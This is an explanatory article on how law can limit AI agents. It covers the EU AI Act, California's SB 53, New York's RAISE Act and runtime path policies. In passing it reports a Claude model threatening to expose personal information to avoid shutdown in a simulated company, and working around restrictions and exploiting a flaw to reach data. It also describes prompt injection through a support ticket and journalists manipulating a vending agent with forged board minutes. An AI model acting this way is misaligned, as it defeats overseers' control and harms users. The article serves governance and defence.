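# How far the law can set guardrails for AI agents

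## What an AI agent is and why acting in steps changes the risk

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with limited human supervision. Agents write and test software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applications. Most of them run on a large language model, the same kind of AI that powers chatbots. A guardrail is a limit on what an agent may do, or on how companies may build and use it. Some guardrails are software and others are legal rules. Legislators are now deciding which limits they can write into statutes, check in practice and keep up to date.

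The law has no settled definition of an AI agent. The European Union's AI Act, the most prominent AI statute, entered into force in August 2024 and regulates "AI systems" in general. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not define "agent". The paper describes an agent by what it does: it breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls on outside software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself (such as by sending an email or making a payment) and adjusts its plan to the results. A system with these features still counts as an AI system under the Act, so the Act covers agents even though nobody wrote it with them in mind.

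### The parts of an agent, and one task from start to finish

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. A fixed automated workflow, such as a monthly payroll run, acts by itself, but a programmer has set the order of the steps in advance. With an agent, the language model chooses each action as the work proceeds. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) bases its definition on this point, saying that the model determines which actions to take, in what order and how many. The same agent can therefore do the same task differently on different occasions. The full sequence of actions it takes on one task is its path, and Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths of a handful of steps and paths of thousands.

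Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a parcel never arrived, and the shop uses an AI agent to resolve complaints. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools as a block of text. The model outputs a plan (find the order, check the delivery, then refund or resend) and a request for its first tool call, a search of the order database. The model cannot open the database itself, so the scaffolding runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model then chooses the next step, such as querying the courier or issuing a refund straight away. This loop continues until the model writes a closing message or the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or length.

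An agent's permissions and memory also matter for the law. Permissions are the tools, data, accounts and money the agent can access. An agent without a refund tool, for example, can promise a refund but can't pay it. Memory is whatever carries over from earlier steps. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on long jobs the agent saves notes and reads them back later. An engineer can change any part of an agent without changing the others. Giving the complaints agent access to the company's bank account, for instance, makes it more dangerous even though the model stays the same.

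### Degrees of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades, and the best-known example is the levels of driving automation for cars. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade agents on five levels by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a design choice, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and follow one request through all five levels. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

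| Level and user's role | How the work gets done | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and searches; the agent suggests queries and summarises on request | Direct everything |
| 2. Collaborator | User and agent divide up a shared plan | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause the agent, request changes |
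| 4. Approver | The agent chooses datasets and a report format, and asks only for log-ins and sign-offs | Approve or reject |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report alone | Read the activity log or hit an emergency off-switch |

If autonomy is a design choice, a legislator could in principle cap it without capping the model's capabilities. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already adopts the five levels for companies that build their own agents, with stricter controls at the higher levels. But an agent's assigned level can be a misleading guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of two agents that pose similar risks in practice, although one earns revenue only after its user clicks "approve" and the other needs no click.

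Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving scale more directly. At the lowest level, A.0, a system acts only as its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates. At A.1 it performs a single task alone, and at A.2 a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control at any time. At A.3 it does most of the work but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it works alone in certain circumstances and the principal steps in outside them, and at A.5 it works with no oversight or control. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system has limited abilities, sound goals and no way to affect anything beyond its confines.

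Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue that regulators need to know more than how autonomous an agent is. An AI financial adviser that recommends trades differs greatly from one that executes them, even if neither gets much supervision. So they add a scale for efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with whether it acts in a simulation, through human intermediaries, or directly on physical objects. An agent that only observes scores 0 in all three settings, and one with comprehensive control of a physical environment scores 5. A third scale grades the complexity of the goals an agent can handle. The efficacy scale leaves a gap for agents that wire money or delete databases, which need no human intermediary and touch no physical object but may do things that can't be undone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as initial guidance and mention reversibility as a possible addition,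 which looks essential for software agents.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a "time horizon" to measure how much work an agent can do unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The agent itself is usually several times faster. GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or two working days.

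METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and puts the earlier trend at a doubling every four months. A fair estimate for late 2026 is that the best agents often finish well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

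The estimate does not apply to all work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In June, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) found that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) had found a substantial improvement, but on tasks with verifiable results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

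### What changes when a system acts in steps

An agent's chance of making an error grows with the number of steps it takes. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step spoils the task, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
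| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Even an agent that errs in only one step out of 100 fails nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks. The table assumes, however, that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

AI agents can correct their own errors. A coding agent, for example, runs its program and, if a test fails, rewrites the faulty line. This is a large part of why agents can finish long tasks. But the result of an early step also becomes part of the text from which the model chooses later steps. A wrong figure at step three can therefore shape everything after it, and the later steps will look consistent with it.

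Failures also cluster by task. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task and found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success on every run, all six runs would agree on only about 3% of those tasks, not two-thirds. So an agent's average success rate is a poor guide to how it will do on a particular job, and running it again may produce the same failure.

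Then there is the question of whether anyone can undo the mistake. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around a restriction to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic puts the real-world impact of these cases at minimal, and counts them as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. (OpenAI had an incident of its own in July 2026, a hacking case involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which METR investigated.)

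Harm can also come from a combination of steps that are each harmless. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails a report to someone outside the company, both of which it is allowed to do. Together the two steps can amount to a leak, which checking each step separately would miss.

Outsiders can manipulate an agent by putting instructions in the text it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. This works because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. For example, someone who wants another customer's account details can write a support ticket that contains an instruction to disclose them, and the agent may follow that instruction when it opens the ticket. Chatbots are also vulnerable, but an agent can do more harm because it has access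 to the accounts.

Agents also pass work to each other, which can leave no single agent responsible for keeping a rule. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a bank where one agent advises clients and another trades, with a legal barrier between the two sides to keep information about confidential deals out of the market. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the restricted data. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, and only someone who can see the steps both agents took would notice the breach.

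### Three trials with a vending machine

The best-documented example of an agent left to run for weeks is a snack shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In a trial that Anthropic reported in June 2025, the company and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation firm, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop, which consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit. It could search the web, message customers on Slack (a workplace chat service), change prices and email Andon Labs to request restocking. It also kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

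Claudius found suppliers quickly and turned down orders for harmful goods, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into one discount after another. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% employee discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a day or so, it also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver products by hand, and Anthropic never established why.

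The second round, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. It also got a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the business made money despite the manager. It gives more credit to instructions that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. This is a judgement, because Anthropic changed models, tools and instructions along the way and had no comparison group.

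The third trial took place at the Wall Street Journal, where the customers had no stake in the shop's success. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, covers three weeks from mid-November 2025, when nearly 70 journalists took part. One of them persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Another cited an invented company rule, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away and ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

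Andon Labs and Anthropic then installed the improved version with its manager. It held firm for a while but gave way when a journalist produced forged board minutes suspending the manager's authority. Claudius passed the news to Seymour Cash, which accepted it. The companies suggested that the model had lost track of its original instructions as messages filled its context window.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that the system that had improved in Anthropic's offices lost the $1,000, but Stern's account puts that loss in the first week, under the older model. The newer version also ended up giving everything away. Its record among friendly colleagues did not predict how it would behave among people trying to fool it. The manager was a weak safeguard because, as Anthropic notes, it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind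 spots, so an argument that worked on one agent was likely to work on the other. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that AI-run stores and cafes nonetheless appeared within a year of the first vending machine.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a legal problem in the story. Claudius went wrong over weeks of dealings with people, not in a single output that an inspector could have tested for in advance. They argue that the AI Act rests on the unstated assumptions that a system has clear bounds when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that human actors with well-defined roles divide the responsibility.

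### Who stands behind an agent, and two kinds of guardrail

The model developer trains the underlying model; EU law calls it the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The system provider builds a product, such as an agent, around a model. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to use. In the newsroom trial, Anthropic was the model developer, Andon Labs built the hardware and software around the model, and the Journal was the deployer. One company can hold more than one role, as Anthropic did when it ran the shop in its own office. Nannini and colleagues explain that when different companies provide the model and the agent, the AI Act treats the two as separate objects with separate duties.

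The split matters because each party knows different things. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, and the deployer is usually the first to see what the agent does with real customers. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen these gaps in knowledge. In a small example from the newsroom trial, an Anthropic manager told Stern that the model behind Claudius had fewer guardrails than the versions Claude's ordinary users get, which a deployer could hardly have worked out from the vending machine.

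A guardrail is technical when software enforces it and legal when the law requires it. In the second vending trial, Anthropic gave Claudius no access to a payment interface, so a human had to make every purchase. This technical guardrail held however persuasive the customers were. An instruction not to overspend would have been weaker. Kaptein and colleagues stress that instructions make bad behaviour less likely but cannot stop an action once the model has chosen it.

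Access controls can stop an action, but they usually don't account for earlier ones, so an agent allowed to both read the database and send email can leak data. Filters that scan each message for sensitive content miss the leak if the message looks harmless. An agent that can write programs could also write one that bypasses checks inside its own code. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a control outside the agent that checks each proposed action against all the steps so far.

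In the same trial, an Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to go ahead. A colleague then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a US law of 1958 that bans this kind of contract, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. Nothing in the agents' software enforced the ban. It worked because a person who knew the law happened to be reading the chat. For a rule to hold when nobody is reading, legislators must place a duty on the developer, the provider or the deployer, and word it so that one of them can build it into the system.

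## Which agents and which companies a law covers

Legislators have used three criteria to decide which AI systems and companies a law covers. The first is *intended use*, which covers systems sold for sensitive jobs, such as hiring. The second is *model capability*, which covers systems built on powerful models. Capability is hard to measure directly, so statutes go by the amount of computation used to train the model. The third is *developer size*, measured by a company's revenue or spending. The EU AI Act relies mainly on intended use and adds a computation threshold for the largest models, while California and New York combine computation with revenue.

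### Intended use in the EU AI Act

A product must first count as an AI system under Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. The definition covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Agents easily meet this definition, but most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines. The Act can also apply to American vendors because, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it covers systems whose output people use in the EU.

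Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. Article 6(1) concerns products, such as machinery and lifts, that are covered by the existing EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A system that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

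Article 6(2) matters more for office agents. It points to Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed under each area of Annex III count. Nannini and colleagues classify common types of agent by what they do. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that processes invoices is not, unless it begins to assess people's creditworthiness. Deploying software to a company's servers does not bring a coding agent under Annex III, even though a mistake there could do serious damage.

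The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market, and national authorities supervise the result. Classification was difficult even before agents became common. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, the German initiative appliedAI reviewed 106 business uses of AI and could not clearly classify nearly 40% of them. Both the Act and the software have changed since then, so that figure does not measure today's uncertainty. But Gardhouse and colleagues see a new difficulty with agents, because it is hard to know in advance what customers will use a general-purpose system for.

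### A disclaimer is not enough

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how this applies to systems with many uses, such as all-purpose agents. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the product's examples or marketing promote the uses it rules out. Any limits must be clear, concrete and the same across all materials.

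On this reading, many general office agents are high-risk by default. Under the Commission's general test for exclusions, a vendor can avoid this by rewriting its documents, without changing the software. An agent whose manuals, contracts and advertisements all exclude recruitment could still rank CVs when asked. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says consultation on them closed on 23 July and the final version was due by the end of the year.

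Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate their characteristics. In the European Commission's recruitment examples, software that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, while software that scores applicants is high-risk. A tool that writes job descriptions from qualifications a recruiter has chosen is also exempt, but it becomes high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself.

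Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class. In one of the Commission's examples, recruiters have full discretion to override a ranking tool, but the tool is still high-risk because they rely on its scores as a main input. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't cite that oversight as the reason its system isn't high-risk.

The Commission also assesses linked components together, so a vendor can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a hiring agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler. But the draft is inconsistent about how far this rule extends. One paragraph applies it to agentic systems only if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and the next keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are genuinely separable. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any system within "complex interconnected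 systems, such as agentic AI systems", with no such condition. Read literally, that paragraph would make an interview scheduler high-risk just because it runs inside a larger agent. The narrower reading makes more sense, but providers need the final text to confirm it.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Agents are easy to repurpose, so it matters who is legally responsible for a new use. Under Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of a system already on the market in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a deployer's. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

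Under Article 25(2), which the Digital Omnibus rewrote, the original provider stops being the provider of the specific system. It must still help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. It does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

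There is a fair reason for the exception, since without it any customer could create work for a vendor by choosing a use the vendor had ruled out. But a carefully written exclusion then protects the vendor from both high-risk status and having to help. The customer has a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information needed to meet them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have in some settings shifted the management of risk onto end-users, who had little practical control over it. Article 25(2) could encourage agent vendors to do the same.

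### Computation and revenue in California and New York

Training computation, *C*, is the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. By this rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

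That hypothetical model would be above the EU's threshold for training compute but below the one in California and New York. Under the EU Act, as Nannini and colleagues explain, a general-purpose model belongs to the "systemic risk" class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations or if the Commission designates it. The developer then has extra duties, however the model is used. The threshold in California and New York is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

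California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. The AGORA database of AI laws has its full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), now match California's almost word for word.

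| Term | Test in both statutes |
|---|---|
| Foundation model | Trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks |
| Frontier model | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power |
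| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year |

Only large developers have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but a company with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is still a frontier developer with some duties. In New York, the State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, limits the Act to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

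New York's RAISE Act began with a different test. The version signed in December 2025 identified developers by how much they spent on computing, although lawmakers had already agreed to switch to revenue (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. Revenue is easier to look up, but it can come from any product or service, whereas spending on computing follows the activity that creates the model.

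Neither state's law defines an agent. Both come closest in their definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The listed causes include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime, such as theft, if a human did it. The laws therefore cover some of what agents might do, but they place the duties on the company that trained the model. A company that builds an agent around someone else's model, or uses such an agent, has no duties under either law.

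### An office assistant that starts ranking applicants

Suppose a company with 300 employees and an office in Paris buys an assistant agent to schedule meetings, including job interviews. A software vendor built the agent on a large developer's model. A few months later, a manager gives the agent access to 200 applications and tells it to rank them and book interviews with the top ten.

The Commission gives interview scheduling as an example of an exempt task, where the software matches calendars and sends reminders but has no influence on who gets the job. Its examples of high-risk uses include ranking applicants to decide whom to interview. An agent that ranks people by evaluating their personal data is also profiling them, so no exemption applies.

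| Trigger | While the agent schedules | Once it ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, if the vendor consistently limits the agent to scheduling | Not high-risk; the vendor is the provider | High-risk if the company has changed the purpose, which makes the company the provider |
| Intended use, if the vendor sells an all-purpose assistant without consistent exclusions | High-risk already; the vendor is the provider | High-risk; the vendor is still the provider |
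| Training computation | Depends on the model: above 10²⁵ operations in the EU, above 10²⁶ in the two states | No change |
| Developer size | Depends on the model developer's revenue in the previous year | No change |

Intended use is the only criterion affected by what the manager did, because the training computation and the developer's revenue are the same whether the agent books a meeting room or turns down 190 people. If the office had been in Sacramento or Albany, neither the company nor the vendor would have had a duty under SB 53 or RAISE at either stage. Other laws, including those on hiring discrimination, would still apply. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) reproduces the clause under which RAISE adds to existing duties without replacing any.

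The entry that says "if the company has changed the purpose" leaves open what counts as a change. Repurposing conventional software usually takes a project, with a budget and someone in charge, but here it took one typed instruction. If that instruction counts, any employee can make the employer a provider without knowing it. If it doesn't, the agent is ranking applicants while its only provider is a vendor that ruled out that use. The Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and for agents this is the most important case to settle in them.

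Because an agent chooses its own intermediate steps, it can move from an exempt task to a high-risk one partway through a job. A manager's instruction to "book interviews with the strongest candidates" sounds like scheduling and doesn't ask for a ranking, but the agent can't carry it out without judging the applicants. Under the Act, classification happens before the sale, when nobody has yet seen the steps the agent will choose.

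### Capable agents below the thresholds

SB 53 contains useful criteria for judging thresholds. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers know their training computation in advance because they plan large training runs, but outsiders can only estimate the figure if the developer keeps it private. Revenue is simple, and outsiders can check it when a company publishes accounts. But a heavily funded start-up may have very little revenue, and a company that grows quickly does not count as large until the following calendar year. Outsiders can read about intended use in the vendor's documents, but classifying it takes judgement and the vendor controls the wording.

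Computation thresholds may not pick out the right agents, because an agent's abilities also depend on its scaffolding, its tools and how long it can run. A small company can improve all of these without training a model. It can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). The National Law Review noted that the earlier RAISE definition expressly included distilled models. The amended section has no such clause, so a distilled model counts only if it passes the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

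Neither state exempts open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Making a frontier model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so the original developer has the same duties as one that keeps its model private. But someone who downloads the model, removes its safeguards and builds an agent on it is probably not a frontier developer. The statutes define a frontier developer by the computing power that person has used or intends to use, and the downloader uses a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ operations. A little doubt remains because the statutes count the original training run when adding up a modified model's computation. In the EU, the downloader could be the provider of a new system, with the high-risk duties if the intended use falls under Annex III.

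Makers of tools can fall outside all these categories. Suppose a payments company writes the connector through which a customer service agent issues refunds, and sets no upper limit on the amount. The connector follows fixed instructions and infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system under Article 3(1), although it determines how much money the agent can lose. If the connector were supplied for a high-risk system, the amended Article 25(4) would require its maker and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But a refund agent is not normally high-risk, and the requirement does not cover tools released to the public under a free and open-source licence. SB 53 and RAISE create no category for toolmakers. This is a real gap, because an agent's permissions often matter more than its model. It would be sensible to make the system provider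 answer for the tools it connects, since regulating every piece of software that an agent might call is hardly possible.

### The case for narrow coverage

Legislators left many of these companies out on purpose. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill is much narrower than its predecessor, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and targets developers of the most powerful and expensive models. The European Commission similarly explains that Annex III is a closed list because most AI systems, even in the eight areas it covers, should not carry the regulatory burden.

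There is a good argument for limiting a law on catastrophic risk to a handful of rich companies. If dangerous abilities appear first in the most expensive models, such a law will catch them early and cost everyone else nothing. A fixed threshold may also cover more models over time. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says more could cross it as computing improves and investment continues, which is one reason for the yearly review.

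However, the argument depends on more dangerous models costing more to train, and better training methods weaken that link by producing the same abilities with less computation. The argument also applies poorly to ordinary harm. An agent doesn't need a frontier model to leak a customer database or reject qualified applicants, and the harm to the people affected doesn't depend on the revenue of the company that trained the model. California's legislature conceded part of this in the statute, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

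## Wording a duty so that an agent's actions can be checked against it

The online shop's complaints agent can issue refunds, and a legislator who wants to limit the damage from wrong ones can word the duty in three ways. A precise rule sets a specific limit, such as no payment above €200 without a person's confirmation. An open standard describes the conduct the law expects, such as reasonable care in paying refunds. A process duty requires the company to assess the risk of wrong refunds, act on what it finds and document the work.

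| Wording | Who fills in the content | When someone can detect a breach | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | The legislator, in advance | Before the payment goes out | The agent does harm that the rule doesn't mention |
| Open standard | A court or regulator, case by case | Usually after the harm | Engineers don't know in advance what to build |
| Process duty | The company | When an inspector reads its records | The company completes every step and the agent still does harm |

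Software can enforce a precise rule before any money moves. But agents are good at finding ways around obstacles. If the payment tool rejects a refund of €600, the agent may try three refunds of €200, each of which complies. A cap on the total paid to one customer in a month prevents this, provided that the system checking the cap has access to the earlier payments.

An open standard works better for situations no one foresaw. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a company can't excuse itself by saying its agent is unpredictable. Negligence law generally requires that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about, and published incidents have already shown that agents exceed their instructions. This argument is strong in court, but it gives an engineer little guidance on where to set an agent's refund limit. The same would be true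 of a duty of care for AI developers, an idea raised in the US Senate.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act imposes a process duty on providers of high-risk systems, who must run and keep reviewing a risk management system throughout the AI's life. Gardhouse and colleagues think an ongoing duty suits agents better than a single test before sale, because many failures appear only in use. However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Deployers decide which tools and accounts the agent gets, but their duties are mostly to monitor the system and keep logs.

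### Article 15 and tasks without a right answer

Article 15 is the Act's main standard for how well a system works. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. The provider must include the accuracy level and the method of measuring it in the instructions for use. As Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

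Accuracy is easy to test when there is an answer key. An engineer can run an image classifier on labelled pictures and count the mistakes. Some of the work of an agent that reads job applications can be tested this way, such as extracting an applicant's years of experience, but there is no answer key for choosing the ten best applicants out of 200. A provider could measure how often the agent agrees with past recruiters and call that accuracy, but this would reward the agent for copying their prejudices. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities when allocating scarce housing assistance, a task with no single correct answer.

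Requiring consistency doesn't solve this, because an agent can rank applicants very consistently by a bad criterion. The Act doesn't define consistency, and in practice testers look at how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most useful of the three for agents, because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions and can be checked without a set of correct answers. It might also cover harm that arises between systems, as when pricing algorithms at German petrol stations learned to keep margins high at drivers' expense. But Article 15 describes robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, and its remedies are backups and fail-safe plans. In an Anthropic experiment they recount, Claude worked in a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information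 unless they cancelled the plan. No component had failed, so a backup system would not have prevented the threat.

Part of the standard can still become a concrete check. Article 15 also requires resilience against manipulation, including prompt injection. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a policy under which an agent may not act on personal data until a separate step has classified that data. An inspector can then look for that step in the record of the agent's actions.

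### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues build their whole proposal on checks of this kind. Before an agent takes a step, software outside the agent evaluates a policy function, which they write as

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

| Input | What it contains | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details, such as its purpose and owner | The complaints agent |
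| P | The path so far, with the input and output of each step | It has read a support ticket and a customer record |
| s\* | The action the agent proposes, including its content but not its result | An email to an outside address |
| Σ | Facts shared across all the company's agents | Which agents have accessed which kinds of data |

The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. For most policies this is 0 or 1. The same inputs must give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

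If several policies apply, the policy engine software combines their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one of them: *v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… . For example, scores of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to 0.44. Depending on the result, the engine allows the action, pauses it for a person to review, or blocks it and ends the task.

Now suppose that the agent may read customer records and may send email, but may not email the contents of the records to outsiders. A list of allowed actions can't express this rule. Consider two runs:

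- The agent reads the product catalogue, then emails a supplier.
- The agent reads a customer record, then emails a stranger.

A list can allow or forbid the proposed email based only on the agent's identity and the type of action. Both are the same in the two runs, so the list must allow the email in both or forbid it in both. If it allows email, the customer's data can leak, and if it forbids email, the agent can't write to the supplier.

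Kaptein and colleagues' policy against leaks also takes account of the earlier steps. Each data source carries a sensitivity label, and the engine remembers the highest label the agent has touched. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the policy returns that label divided by the maximum. With labels from 0 to 5, a run could go like this:

| Proposed step | Highest label touched before the step | Score |
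|---|---|---|
| Read a support ticket (label 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Read a customer record (label 4) | 1 | 0 |
| Email an outside address | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

Without the second step, the email would score only 0.2. A company might let that through and block anything above 0.7.

The policy depends on what the agent has read, though, not on what the email says. It would therefore also stop the agent from doing its job of answering the customer whose record it has just opened. The company could add an exception for the address stored in that record. An attacker who asks for someone else's details would still get nothing, because the address wouldn't match. Comparing the email's text with the record is harder. Software can easily find a copied account number, but it may miss a paraphrase such as "the woman on the corner is behind with her payments".

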